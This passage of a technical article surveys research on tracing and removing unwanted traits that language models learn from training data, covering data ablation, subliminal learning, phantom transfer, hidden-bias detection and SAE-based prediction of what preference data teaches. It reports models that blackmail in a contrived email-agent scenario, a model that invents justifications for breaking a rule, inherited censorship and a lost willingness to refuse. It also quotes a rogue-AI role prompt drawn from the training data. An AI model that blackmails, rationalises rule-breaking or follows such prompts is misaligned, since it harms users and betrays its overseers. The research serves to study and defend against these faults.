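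The way the Allen Institute produced the pairs suggests one explanation. If GPT-4o graded replies partly on whether they followed instructions, a harmful reply that kept to a 50-word limit could have scored higher than a refusal, even though the refusal would have scored higher without the limit. Developers could check this by counting how often the accepted reply complies with a harmful request, with and without a formatting instruction. If the rates differed, they could remove just enough pairs to make them equal, then retrain. If the retrained model gave fewer harmful replies, that would support this explanation, which a high position in the ranking cannot do.

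## Removing or replacing suspect training data

An attribution score is a prediction about a model that nobody has trained yet. In a data ablation, developers train that model and measure it. If $m(D)$ is the rate of the fault after training on a dataset $D$, and $S$ is the suspect part of the data, the effect of removing $S$ is

$$\Delta(S) = m(D \setminus S) - m(D).$$

Removing or replacing suspect data and then retraining is the strongest causal test of a data diagnosis because it changes the supposed cause itself. It requires no theory of how the network works and none of the approximations behind influence functions. Even MAGIC's scores need this check, because according to *MathaMAGICal* (2026), the calculation overflows over thousands of pretraining steps, and only retraining can show whether scores from a stabilised version predict the effect of removing data.

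The test needs at least one training run per hypothesis, and usually several, because two runs on the same data can differ. In one experiment in *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026), three copies of a model trained with different random seeds showed a bad behaviour at rates between 21 and 31 per cent, so a five-point drop in a single run could easily be due to chance. Removing data also shortens training, so a fair test includes a control that removes a random sample of the same size. Training with three seeds on each of the full, filtered and randomly reduced datasets takes nine runs, which would cost about $160,000 at the SFT price for the larger Olmo 3 model. Small models are far cheaper to train. In another of his experiments, Conmy paid about $3 to generate the training answers and $30 for a training run.

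### How an ablation can mislead

If the fault becomes rarer, the removed examples contributed to it. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret. Suppose the tutor had learned to praise wrong answers from 10,000 dialogues, any 1,000 of which would have been enough. Developers who divided the dialogues into ten equal parts and removed one part at a time would see no change in any run. They might conclude that the dialogues were harmless, although together they were the whole cause.

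Removing data can also produce a behaviour that the full dataset does not teach. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained a small Llama model to continue lists of random numbers. Training on the full dataset barely changed how often the model named the elephant as its favourite animal (about 17 per cent of the time), because many small effects cancelled out. They then estimated each number's effect on that answer and left out the 27 per cent that most reduced its likelihood. The rate rose to 80 per cent, while leaving out the same share at random made almost no difference.

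An ablation therefore measures the effect the suspect examples have in combination with the rest of the data. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about audits that examine training examples in isolation.

### Why filtering fails

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published two informal reports on where Gemini's behaviour comes from. For one, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, the team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, applied only SFT, and compared them with the production models. Both sets behaved similarly on moral dilemmas, harmful requests, a programming task that offered a chance to cheat, and 50,000 real user prompts. The team had not expected this result and does not extend it to other model families or future versions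 of Gemini. As with sycophancy, later training stages may still have contributed indirectly, through the models that wrote the SFT answers.

If SFT is the source, the obvious repair is to have an LLM judge flag the SFT answers that show an unwanted trait, delete them and retrain. According to Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, this works surprisingly poorly. The team studied three traits that Gemini 3 Flash has after SFT:

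- Negative emotion. Researchers repeatedly tell the model that it is wrong, and a judge rates the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.
- Date confusion. The model summarises documents dated 2026, and the judge counts how often it doubts that the year really is 2026.
- Blackmail. In a highly contrived scenario, an agent that handles a company's email comes across evidence of an affair and could use it as leverage.

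The report calls these hereditary traits because a student model can acquire them by training on a teacher model's answers, a process called distillation. It considers seven explanations for why filtering doesn't remove them.

| Explanation | Why the trait would survive |
|---|---|
| Simple generalisation | Examples too mild for the judge to flag still teach the trait |
| Subliminal learning | Answers from a closely related teacher pass on the trait whatever their subject |
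| Persona from pretraining | The data teaches the model that it is Gemini, and it adds what it learned about Gemini in pretraining |
| Persona from post-training | The remaining answers still suggest an assistant that has the trait |
| Underspecification | The SFT prompts do not cover the test situation, so the model falls back on pretraining |
| Bad prompts | The choice of prompts skews the model, however good the answers are |
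| Fixed in pretraining | Any SFT data would produce an assistant with the trait |

Anthropic researchers and their collaborators discovered subliminal learning by having a teacher model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although nothing in them referred to birds. In the experiments, this happened only when the teacher and student shared a base model.

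The persona explanations assume that training selects a character. A pretrained model can imitate many kinds of writer, and SFT makes it more likely to imitate whichever kind would plausibly have written all the answers in the data. If a model is trained on thousands of a tutor's replies that sound eager to please, it may also praise wrong answers, even if the data contains no such praise.

### Exchanging the teacher

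To choose between the explanations, the team compared Gemini's post-training with that of Olmo 3, which did not show the three traits. They trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data, changing only the answers. One set was the original answers in Olmo's data, written by the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and the others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

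Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the model trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not when it trained on Olmo's. Since the prompts and the pretrained model were the same, the answers must have caused most of the difference. With Kimi and GLM as teachers, the results also tended to follow the teacher's own scores. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched to Olmo's prompts, and the choice of teacher then had little effect.

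The team then swapped answers on small groups of prompts. For date confusion, they swapped answers on the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date.

| Answers to the date prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | high |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini | high |
| Olmo data | Gemini | low |
| Gemini | Olmo data | high |
| None (prompts dropped) | Olmo data | low |

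Dropping the date prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect on the trait, but replacing their answers removed it. Similarly, dropping the 540 prompts where either answer involved roleplay had almost no effect on blackmail, but replacing their answers removed it.

Dropping suspect data and replacing it test different things. When the date prompts are dropped, the model infers how to treat dates from more than 9,000 other answers, all by Gemini, and still doubts the year. When another model answers the date prompts, the student gets several hundred demonstrations of ordinary behaviour, which override what it would have inferred. A successful replacement is therefore a good repair but weaker evidence about the cause. The run that used Gemini's answers only on the date prompts shows that those answers are enough to cause the trait. The other Gemini answers are also enough, so removing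 either group alone doesn't eliminate it.

This is why the team thinks ordinary attribution works poorly for such faults. It usually estimates the effect of removing a few examples, which is close to zero if any large subset can produce the trait. The team's method is entirely black-box, but the team compares it to activation patching, in which circuit researchers replace an activation with one from another prompt rather than setting it to zero.

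The results count against several explanations for date confusion and blackmail. Training on Olmo's answers removed the traits, so they are not fixed in pretraining. The traits also appeared with Olmo's prompts, so Gemini's SFT prompts are not the cause. Subliminal learning is unlikely because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. The three traits also responded differently to the same changes, which is evidence against a single "Gemini" persona that produces them all.

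The remaining explanations are simple generalisation from mild examples and a persona the model inferred from the post-training data, and the experiments do not distinguish between them. When the team mixed the teachers' answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share of them, which slightly favours the persona explanation. But many mild examples could produce the same curve.

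The blackmail results need more caution. Almost every data swap the team tried changed the blackmail rate, even one involving only 89 prompts, and the measurements were noisy. Olmo may avoid blackmail only because it almost never notices the opportunity. But that doesn't fully explain why Gemini improved after training on Olmo's data. That version of Gemini noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other versions did, and it was the least likely to blackmail when it did notice.

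### The same failure in open models

Conmy, working independently, reproduced much of this with open models. Gemma 4 31B blackmails in nearly every run of a similar scenario. Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model from a different developer, blackmailed in 4.7 per cent of runs before it was trained on Gemma's answers to 20,000 prompts, and in 25.8 per cent afterwards. Deleting the 844 prompts related to roleplay left the rate at 26.2 per cent. Rewriting the answers to those prompts with a Qwen model that rarely blackmails reduced it to 8.7 per cent. Blackmail barely transferred to two smaller student models.

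Censorship is a clearer case of a model learning a fault from data with few visible examples to delete. Conmy trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model on answers by Qwen3.5-9B, which often makes false statements about subjects such as Tiananmen. A classifier flagged only 4 of the 20,000 training answers as sensitive. After he removed them, the trained Llama model still denied about 35 per cent of the documented facts in the test, up from 1 per cent before training. He then added 660 questions about China with answers from a more honest model, and the figure fell to about 5 per cent.

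A stricter filter did not help with negative emotion either. One pass by a judge removed 1,011 answers by Gemma 3 27B, and a student trained on the rest scored 0.68 out of 10. Combining several passes removed 1,988 answers and lowered the score only to 0.63, a difference well within the variation between seeds. The inherited emotion was mild, mostly rated 1 or 2, but stronger than in a student taught by Llama. So the teacher mattered here, although it had barely mattered in Google DeepMind's experiment.

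Conmy also tested whether the student had inferred it was Gemma and was acting accordingly. He deleted every training answer that mentioned Google or one of its models, then retrained the student. It no longer identified itself as Gemma, but its answers were just as unhappy. This is fairly direct evidence, at least for this pair of models, that the unhappiness didn't come from a persona learned in pretraining.

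Traits don't always pass from teacher to student. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained models on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is heavily censored on China. The students improved at financial reasoning and showed no more censorship than the original American model. Yu and colleagues work for a company that sells such models, so they had an interest in this result. It is still plausible, because training on a narrow subject probably exposes a student to less of its teacher's behaviour than training on 20,000 varied prompts does.

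The opposite happened in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (koghuashvili, 2026). The teacher model had learned to favour gambles and sometimes to make up justifications for breaking a rule against them. Students from three model families picked up the habit. It could transfer even from dilemmas where both options were allowed, so a filter for rule violations would have had nothing to remove.

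### Many faint signals

Subliminal learning is an unlikely cause of Gemini's date confusion, but it is a pure case of a dataset teaching something that no single example contains. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) explains it through preference gaps. An example's gap is roughly how much better the example fits the teacher with the trait than the same model without the trait. Many gaps are negative, but their average is positive, and the gaps add up over training.

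Suppose the gaps have an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 1. A single example is then almost useless as evidence, because 48 per cent of the gaps are negative. But 10,000 independent examples have an expected total of 500 with a standard deviation of only 100, so the total is almost certain to be positive. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the top 1 per cent average about 2.7, so those 100 examples contribute about 270, more than half of the expected total. A filter that measured the gaps could therefore weaken the trait considerably by removing very few examples, while a judge who read the text would be choosing almost at random.

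In practice, the effects of examples don't simply add up, and restricting the data has so far given only partial protection. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) tested two bans on the number lists that a student model learns from. Both reduced the transfer of an animal preference but didn't stop it.

The trait is easier to find inside the model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single vector in the activations carries it. Instructing the teacher to have the preference has nearly the same effect as adding this vector, and the student learns the vector from the teacher's outputs.

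*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) uses a similar idea to find a trait without knowing what it is. Developers take several datasets written by the same teacher and compute the weight update that each would cause. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average update and $S$ measures how the updates differ between datasets, the estimated trait direction is

$$\tilde u = S^{-1}\bar\Delta.$$

The inverse reduces the influence of anything specific to one dataset, such as its subject, and keeps what all the datasets share. Developers then move the model's weights far in this direction and read its output. In the experiments, the altered model mentioned the hidden trait in reply to unrelated prompts. Moving the weights the other way removes the trait. The method needs several datasets from one teacher, and anything else those datasets share, such as the teacher's style, could also end up in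 the estimate.

### GhostBusters

In phantom transfer, a related effect, a student model can acquire a teacher's bias even when the two belong to different model families. A teacher with a bias, such as admiration for Ronald Reagan, answers ordinary prompts, and researchers delete every answer that refers to the subject of the bias. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire the bias. According to *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026), the researchers who discovered the effect found that none of the filters they tried reliably removed the bias, even when the filtering targeted the right subject.

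*GhostBusters*, a November 2026 post by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, used these datasets to test methods for finding and removing a hidden trait. The details and figures that follow are second-hand, from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post. The datasets covered Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin and the UK. Each of the 4,000 biased answers had a clean counterpart, and Gemma 3 12B was both teacher and student.

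The first task was to name the trait without any hint. GradDiff, a gradient-based method, produced the labels US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. These are themes rather than exact answers, but a developer would know from them where to look. The labels from ActDiff, the competing method, were less clearly related to the four subjects.

Jürß and Liò obtained similar clues from the text alone, which weakens the case for internals here. They used a small separate model to turn each answer $a$ into a vector $\phi(a)$, subtracted the vector of a clean model's answer $r(q)$ to the same prompt $q$, and averaged:

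$$\Phi(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(q,a)\in D}\big(\phi(a) - \phi(r(q))\big).$$

They then looked up the words closest to this average. The words included "spirituality" and "religion" for a dataset biased towards Catholicism, and "telly" and "bloke" for one about the UK. With a clean copy of the teacher for comparison, the method identified the subject with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When the teacher was unknown and they used other models instead, the correlation was 0.46. The text did contain a signal, but it was spread so thinly that it appeared only in the average. The test was easier than a real audit because every answer came from a biased teacher and each dataset had only one bias. A topic word also doesn't show whether the model has learned to like or dislike the subject.

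GhostBusters makes a stronger case for white-box methods in the second task, removing a known trait. The researchers replaced 1 per cent of the biased answers (40 of 4,000) with their clean counterparts, retrained the student and measured how often it mentioned the subject.

| How the researchers chose the answers to replace | Mention rate after retraining |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
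| LLM judge | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic, a new method introduced in the post | 31% |

The judge cut the rate by 9 points, and SwapMagic cut it by 32. Half the effect depended on 40 answers that a reader could not easily pick out, much as in the example with preference gaps. Replacing answers generally worked better than deleting them, as it had for Gemini's date confusion. Some of that advantage comes from adding clean data, since replacing randomly chosen answers also helped.

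Rosser and colleagues are cautious about how widely their findings apply. The methods were slow and expensive, and phantom transfer is an unusually favourable test because the effect of changing the data is easier to estimate there than in most training. Their preliminary results in more realistic settings were negative. Developers also rarely have a clean counterpart for every suspect answer.

### Faults visible in the text

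Filtering works much better when the fault depends on something that has to appear in the text. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes models pretrained on data filtered to remove material on biological risks. Even after further training on 300 million tokens of papers on the subject, these models knew noticeably less about it than models trained on unfiltered data. A model can't easily infer specialised facts from unrelated text. Filtering also helped with OLMo 2, where the highest-ranked preference pairs openly rewarded complying with harmful requests.

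Deleting examples of a habit or attitude may not remove it, because the teacher model's other answers can also convey it. A judge easily found the prompts behind Gemini's date confusion, but deleting them failed because the answers that looked harmless were enough to produce the same behaviour. Developers therefore need to know what behaviour the remaining data would produce, as well as which examples look bad, before they choose a repair.

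The maths tutor is one of the easier cases, because its praise came from a single batch by human writers. If a flattering model had written all the tutor's training dialogues, deleting the replies that contain undeserved praise might change very little. The company would then do better to keep the pupils' wrong answers and have a less flattering teacher write new replies to them. It wouldn't need to find the examples that caused the problem, but the repair might work only in the situations that the new replies cover.

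## Predicting what a dataset will teach before training on it

So far the tutor's developers have started with a fault and looked for its cause. Suppose instead that they haven't yet trained on the 32 batches of new dialogues and want to know what the update will teach the tutor, including things they haven't thought to test.

Predicting what a dataset will teach is a harder test of understanding than tracing a fault afterwards. As the OLMo 2 ranking showed, someone who already knows which way a behaviour changed can nearly always find examples that fit. Someone making a prediction has to work out which examples will affect the model most, and can be wrong. If the developers expect more praise and the retrained tutor praises less, they have misunderstood either the data or how the model learns from it. Predicting whether praise will increase is easier than predicting by how much, and much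 easier than picking praise out of thousands of possible changes without a hint.

### From preference pairs to hypotheses

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) attempt the hardest version of this task in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They work at Goodfire, which is building the technique into a commercial platform. Their main dataset is Dolci, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used to post-train Olmo 3 and which includes about 260,000 preference pairs. Ai2 (2026) notes that the work relied on the individual answers, checkpoints and training recipes that Ai2 had published.

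The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's SFT data. Before any preference training, they ran both answers in every preference pair through this model and used an SAE to record which of about 65,000 features were active on each answer. Single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so the researchers grouped features that tend to be active on the same texts into 814 clusters.

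They then sorted the pairs into 512 groups by the feature clusters active in either answer, ignoring which answer was preferred. If they had sorted the pairs by the difference between preferred and rejected answers, finding such a difference within a group would have been circular.

For pair $i$ and feature cluster $R_m$, the score is

$$u_{i,m} = \frac{1}{|R_m|}\sum_{g \in R_m}\big(\mathbf{1}[g \text{ active in } y_i^+] - \mathbf{1}[g \text{ active in } y_i^-]\big),$$

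where a feature counts as active if it fires on more than 1 per cent of the answer's tokens. If a cluster for praise has ten features, and six are active in the preferred answer and one in the rejected answer, the pair scores 0.5. The researchers compare the average score within a group of pairs $B_k$ with the average over the remaining pairs:

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \operatorname{mean}_{i \in B_k} u_{i,m} - \operatorname{mean}_{i \notin B_k} u_{i,m}.$$

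The subtraction matters because preferred answers may, for example, be longer and so activate more features of every kind. A large positive $\Delta_{k,m}$ suggests that DPO will teach the model more of concept $m$ on the subjects in group $k$. The researchers keep the results that have the same sign in both halves of the data, rank them, have GPT-5-mini describe the clusters, and read examples themselves.

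A second version of the method groups the features that are active in prompts, then compares the preferred and rejected answers to prompts with those features. This can find a habit that the data rewards only in a narrow setting, such as praising people who ask about physics.

### What the R² of 0.9 measures

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model with DPO and collected answers to Dolci prompts from both the original and the trained model. They ran the answers through the SAE and compared the change in each feature cluster with the predicted change. The R² was 0.9 for the first version of the method and 0.58 for the second, whose prompt clusters often cover only about 0.1 per cent of the data.

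The 0.9 figure describes how accurately the method predicts the activity of SAE features in one model's answers to prompts from the training data. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's announcement of the work, presents it as the accuracy with which the method predicts behaviours, but it was calculated without any behavioural evaluation. The same SAE is also used both to make the prediction and to measure the outcome. If a cluster labelled as refusal really tracks apologetic wording, the prediction can be correct for the cluster but wrong about refusals.

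R² used in this way measures how closely the points follow a line, so it doesn't show whether the predicted sizes were right. Predictions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for changes of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 would have an R² of 1.

Bhalla and colleagues also give no baseline for the figure. DPO favours the preferred answers, so the model should move towards whatever those answers contain more of. Counting tables, links and bold text in both sets of answers might therefore predict a good part of the change. The researchers don't compare their predictions with such counts, with text embeddings or with an LLM's reading of the pairs. The result is still informative, because the opposing examples in OLMo 2's data gave some reason to doubt that dataset averages would predict much, yet they seem to predict a lot for broad features, at least in this model.

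### Faults in the Dolci data

The method's practical value depends more on the faults it found, the most serious of which was a predicted loss of refusals. In some groups of pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, often because the request was framed as fiction. One prompt cast the model as a rogue AI in a world without ethics and asked it to find a drug dealer. Safety benchmarks confirmed the prediction. DPO raised the rate of harmful replies in all four models tested, from 7.4 to 19.7 per cent in the largest, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a different preference dataset, Tulu 3.

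The prompt-based version found narrower faults. When users asked for resources on sensitive subjects, such as the stigma of unemployment, the preferred answers contained many more links, and the trained model produced links, most of which did not exist. When users asked confused or nonsensical questions about physics, the preferred answers praised them for thinking deeply. Sycophancy increased only in settings like this one, so Goodfire's evaluations showed almost none of the general increase it had expected.

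One cluster consisted of requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The preferred answers contained the scene in detail, while the rejected ones were refusals. A developer is unlikely to have written an evaluation for this. Another cluster taught the model to recognise well-known AI benchmarks from their descriptions, which could make its scores on them less trustworthy.

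The researchers then tried to prevent each fault by changing the data or the training objective. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the best repair they found for each fault.

| Fault | Before DPO | After DPO | After DPO with the best repair | Share of the increase undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 15.7% | 21.7% | 4.0% | more than all |
| Invented links, over 100 prompts | 37 | 412 | 354 | 15% |
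| Praise for nonsense physics (scale of 1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 | 44% |
| Fan-fiction traits (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | 7% |
| Naming a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% | 23% | 12% |

Only the loss of refusals was fully repaired. One successful method removed the 5 per cent of pairs that most clearly rewarded compliance over refusal. The other, called reward shaping, kept every pair but changed the DPO loss to

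$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\Delta_\theta + \lambda(s^+ - s^-)\big).$$

Here $\Delta_\theta$ is the usual DPO comparison between the new model and its reference copy, $s^+$ and $s^-$ measure how strongly the preferred and rejected answers express refusal, and $\lambda$ is negative. At the start of training $\Delta_\theta$ is zero, so an ordinary pair pulls on the model's weights with a strength of 0.5. With $\lambda = -2$, a pair whose preferred answer complies ($s^+ = -1$) and whose rejected answer refuses ($s^- = 1$) gets an offset of 4, which reduces its pull to $\sigma(-4)$, or about 0.02. A pair that rewards refusal gets the opposite offset, which raises its pull to about 0.98. Reward shaping can therefore make a model more cautious than it was before DPO, whereas filtering only removes some of what the data would teach.

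With reward shaping, the Llama model also complied with fewer harmless requests, 84.4 per cent compared with 98.8 per cent after ordinary DPO. With filtering, it complied with 96.0 per cent of them, and harmful replies fell to 15.6 per cent, almost exactly the level before DPO. Both methods kept most of the gain in general accuracy. Neither method required the SAE at this stage, because the researchers scored refusal with a difference-of-means direction. Developers who had noticed the problem on an ordinary safety benchmark could have built the same direction.

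The other repairs were weaker, and only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. That repair used a plain text search to delete 9,732 pairs with links in the preferred answer, and it worked better than reward shaping with an internal direction. Deleting the fan-fiction cluster left the fan-fiction score slightly higher, at 3.91. The researchers later found a much larger cluster of the same stories in the SFT data, so the model had already been trained on the genre before DPO began. As with Gemini's inherited traits, removing the examples found to teach a behaviour did not necessarily prevent it.

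Bhalla and colleagues suggest that these narrow behaviours are too entangled with others, and too rare in the data, for their methods to separate. As support, they show that reward shaping can make a model more playful in general, or more poetic when applied only to about 6,400 creative-writing pairs. But strengthening a trait is a different problem from blocking one, because other sources of the trait in the data matter only when blocking it.

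The researchers also planted a fault, alluding to a real episode at OpenAI. They rewrote about 5 per cent of the SFT and preference data to mention goblins, and the trained model then mentioned them in about half of its answers. All four repairs they tried reduced this substantially. The paper's account supports Goodfire's claim to have shown that it can fix a known fault, but not its claim to have shown that it can find one, because the researchers built their goblin direction from new examples written to contain goblins and so did not have to discover what was wrong.

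### Predicting changes in values

Another group of researchers tried to predict broader changes, in the values a model expresses. They used about 44,000 questions, each of which forces a choice between two of 265 values, such as emotional support and efficiency. They calculated a score for each value from the model's answers before and after training. In Olmo 3 7B, the largest changes came during SFT and DPO. SFT made the model more cautious, and DPO made it less cautious, which agrees with the loss of refusals that Bhalla and colleagues found.

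For each training example they computed a vector $d_i$ for the change that the example seems to encourage. For each value they computed a vector $v$ from answers that express it. The predicted change is the average agreement between the two:

$$\hat c_v = v \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i.$$

They ranked the values by $\hat c_v$ and measured how well this ranking matched the ranking of actual changes. The vectors came from the model's gradients, its activations, or a separate text-embedding model, which turns text into a vector without access to the model being trained. For activations and text embeddings, $d_i$ for a preference pair is the difference between the vectors of the preferred and rejected answers.

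Most of the correlations were positive. Text embeddings were better predictors for SFT, and activations were better for DPO. Activations were also better for a narrow dataset of buggy code. Training on it weakened some of the model's safety-related values. The embeddings represented the data as ordinary programming questions and failed to predict this change, while predictions from activations correlated moderately with it. This fits the idea that what a model learns depends on how it represents the data, though one dataset is weak evidence.

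Many of the 265 values overlap. For instance, a model often expresses respect for intellectual property, like many other cautious values, by refusing a request. Suppose half the values depend on refusal and training makes the model refuse less. A method that detects only this change will place those values below the rest and get a good correlation, although it has made one correct prediction rather than 265.

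The researchers rebuilt the test with questions and model answers that avoided refusals. The changes were still correlated with refusal, though less strongly, probably because the cautious values also change together for other reasons. Some predictions were more accurate than refusal alone could explain, and refusal by itself does not predict which way a model will change. The researchers still call the results somewhat inconclusive and suspect that their approximations are too simple. The R² of 0.9 may similarly overstate predictive accuracy if many of the 814 feature clusters rise and fall together, as clusters for different kinds of formatting might.

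The approximation failed on a dataset meant to make models harmless. The preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, so the difference between them pointed towards safety, but Olmo became less safe when it trained on this data. The likely reason is that the approximation leaves out Olmo's own answers, which would have been much safer than even the preferred ones. If Olmo's own answers rate 8 out of 10 for safety, the preferred ones 4 and the rejected ones 2, the difference within each pair is positive, but imitating the preferred answers still makes Olmo less safe.

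The model's starting point mattered in another experiment too. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 16,000 of Olmo's preference pairs, training changed its values more, and more predictably, than training on the original pairs did. Swapping didn't change the size of the difference between the two answers in each pair, but the swapped pairs reinforced the caution that Olmo had already learned. Even an accurate description of the data can't explain this result on its own.

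### Imitating training with a single vector

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, take the model's starting point into account by using the model to imitate the result of training. They run every training example through the model, average the activations at the last token to get a vector $\bar h$, and add it to the activations while the model answers a test question:

$$\tilde a = a + \alpha \bar h.$$

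The data came from teachers with hidden preferences, and people and language models then removed anything that seemed related to those preferences. If the altered model names the panda as its favourite animal more often, the researchers predict that training on the data will have the same effect. These results are for Qwen3-14B.

| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
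| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predicted direction is right in three of four cases, and the predicted size is close in two. *From Data to Behavior* calls the prediction reliable in its abstract, which seems too strong. The collapse for New York also happened when the researchers trained on ordinary data with no hidden preference, so fine-tuning itself had an effect that the added vector did not reproduce.

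Choosing the strength $\alpha$ is another problem. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and used the best result as the prediction, but developers who haven't trained the model yet have no outcome to compare the results with. In a separate test on the Reagan data, raising $\alpha$ from 2 to 3 lowered the predicted rate from around 20 per cent to below 12 per cent, and the model's text began to break down at $\alpha = 3$.

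They also predicted how often the model would give unsafe answers after training on four other datasets. The rate rose for all four, as predicted. But the method ranked two sets of ordinary instructions as riskier than two sets of code, when the code sets actually raised the rate more.

The method takes about 450 seconds for the Qwen model, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for fine-tuning it. That saving is modest when a short training run would give the actual answer, though it would matter more for a larger model. Developers also have to know which question to ask, and nothing in the method would lead them to ask about pandas.

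### What an LLM could find by reading the data

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o read the same data, and it detected none of the hidden preferences. The comparison was bound to favour methods that use model internals, because language models had already helped to screen out any example that revealed a preference. The result also doesn't rule out other black-box methods. Jürß and Liò, for instance, detected hidden biases in similar data by averaging text embeddings.

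The Dolci faults are much easier to see. Any competent reader would notice if a preferred answer began by congratulating the user, or contained a dozen links, and the rejected answer did not. At the price of the judge in the OLMo 2 comparison, scoring every answer in Dolci would cost about $340, and describing the differences in writing would cost more.

The harder part is noticing which differences form a pattern. The fan-fiction cluster makes up about 0.3 per cent of the preference data, so a random sample of 1,000 pairs would contain about three from it, and an LLM might well dismiss them as oddities. To find the pattern, the LLM would have to describe every pair, and software would have to group the descriptions by type of prompt. Kempf and colleagues did something similar to compare two models' replies. Bhalla and colleagues also rely on an LLM to describe their clusters and on people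 to read the examples, so the SAE mainly sorts the data.

Text embeddings might also do this sorting. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which Bhalla and colleagues cite as similar earlier work, describes preference data by splitting text embeddings into readable features. This doesn't require the internals of the model that will train on the data. Bhalla and colleagues go further by training a model and checking their hypotheses against it, but they don't test whether text embeddings would have produced the same hypotheses.

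Goodfire's method measures how the preferred and rejected answers differ in the model's representation before training. Goodfire argues that this directly measures what the model will learn, whereas an LLM has to guess. But Goodfire still has to infer that the model will learn those differences, and an LLM that compared the same answers could make the same inference. Internals should help most when the text looks harmless to a reader but the model's representation of it shows a problem. Buggy code is a doubtful example of this, because an LLM could probably spot the bugs that the text embeddings missed, and an LLM that knew about emergent misalignment might even predict the wider effect.

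Ai2's releases allow a direct comparison with fairly little compute, because no new model has to be trained. Researchers could give an LLM the Dolci pairs, prompt it to list the likely changes from training in order of size, and produce the same kind of list with the SAE method. They could then score both lists with behavioural evaluations of the published Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after DPO. The LLM's training data would need to exclude the fish finding.

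## Sparse autoencoders against linear probes and prompting

Goodfire sorted preference pairs with an SAE but did not check whether a simpler tool would have sorted them just as well. Other researchers have compared SAEs with simpler tools, but on easier tasks, usually recognising a concept in a text or steering a model towards it. SAEs have mostly done worse than linear probes at recognising concepts and worse than plain instructions at steering.

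### How an SAE learns its features

An SAE turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, one for each feature, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and $z_j$ is the amount of direction $j$ that goes into the reconstruction. Training minimises, on average over many activations,

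$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second sums the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose the tutor's activation is (3, 4) when it praises a wrong answer. A dictionary with one direction for praise, (1, 0), and another for wrong answers, (0, 1), needs the amounts 3 and 4, for a penalty of $7\lambda$. With a third direction, (0.6, 0.8), the SAE can rebuild the same activation from a single feature at strength 5, for a penalty of $5\lambda$. Training therefore favours a separate feature for undeserved praise, provided the combination is common enough to justify a direction in the dictionary. This feature would be useful to the developers, but the SAE learns it because it lowers the penalty, and the tutor itself may still handle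 praise and correctness separately.

The penalty also makes active features too weak. Minimising $(5-c)^2 + \lambda c$ gives $c = 5 - \lambda/2$ rather than 5. Later designs limit the number of active features more directly. TopK SAEs keep only the largest few entries of $z$, and JumpReLU SAEs set an entry to zero only if it falls below a learned threshold.

All these designs assume, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, that a dictionary that rebuilds activations well from a few items should consist of the features the model really has. If so, a classifier built on a few SAE features should have an advantage over an ordinary probe, which has thousands of weights and can fit any accidental difference between the labelled examples. The SAE classifier can fit fewer such differences, so researchers expected it to cope better with unfamiliar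 texts, scarce data and wrong labels.

### Recognising harmful requests

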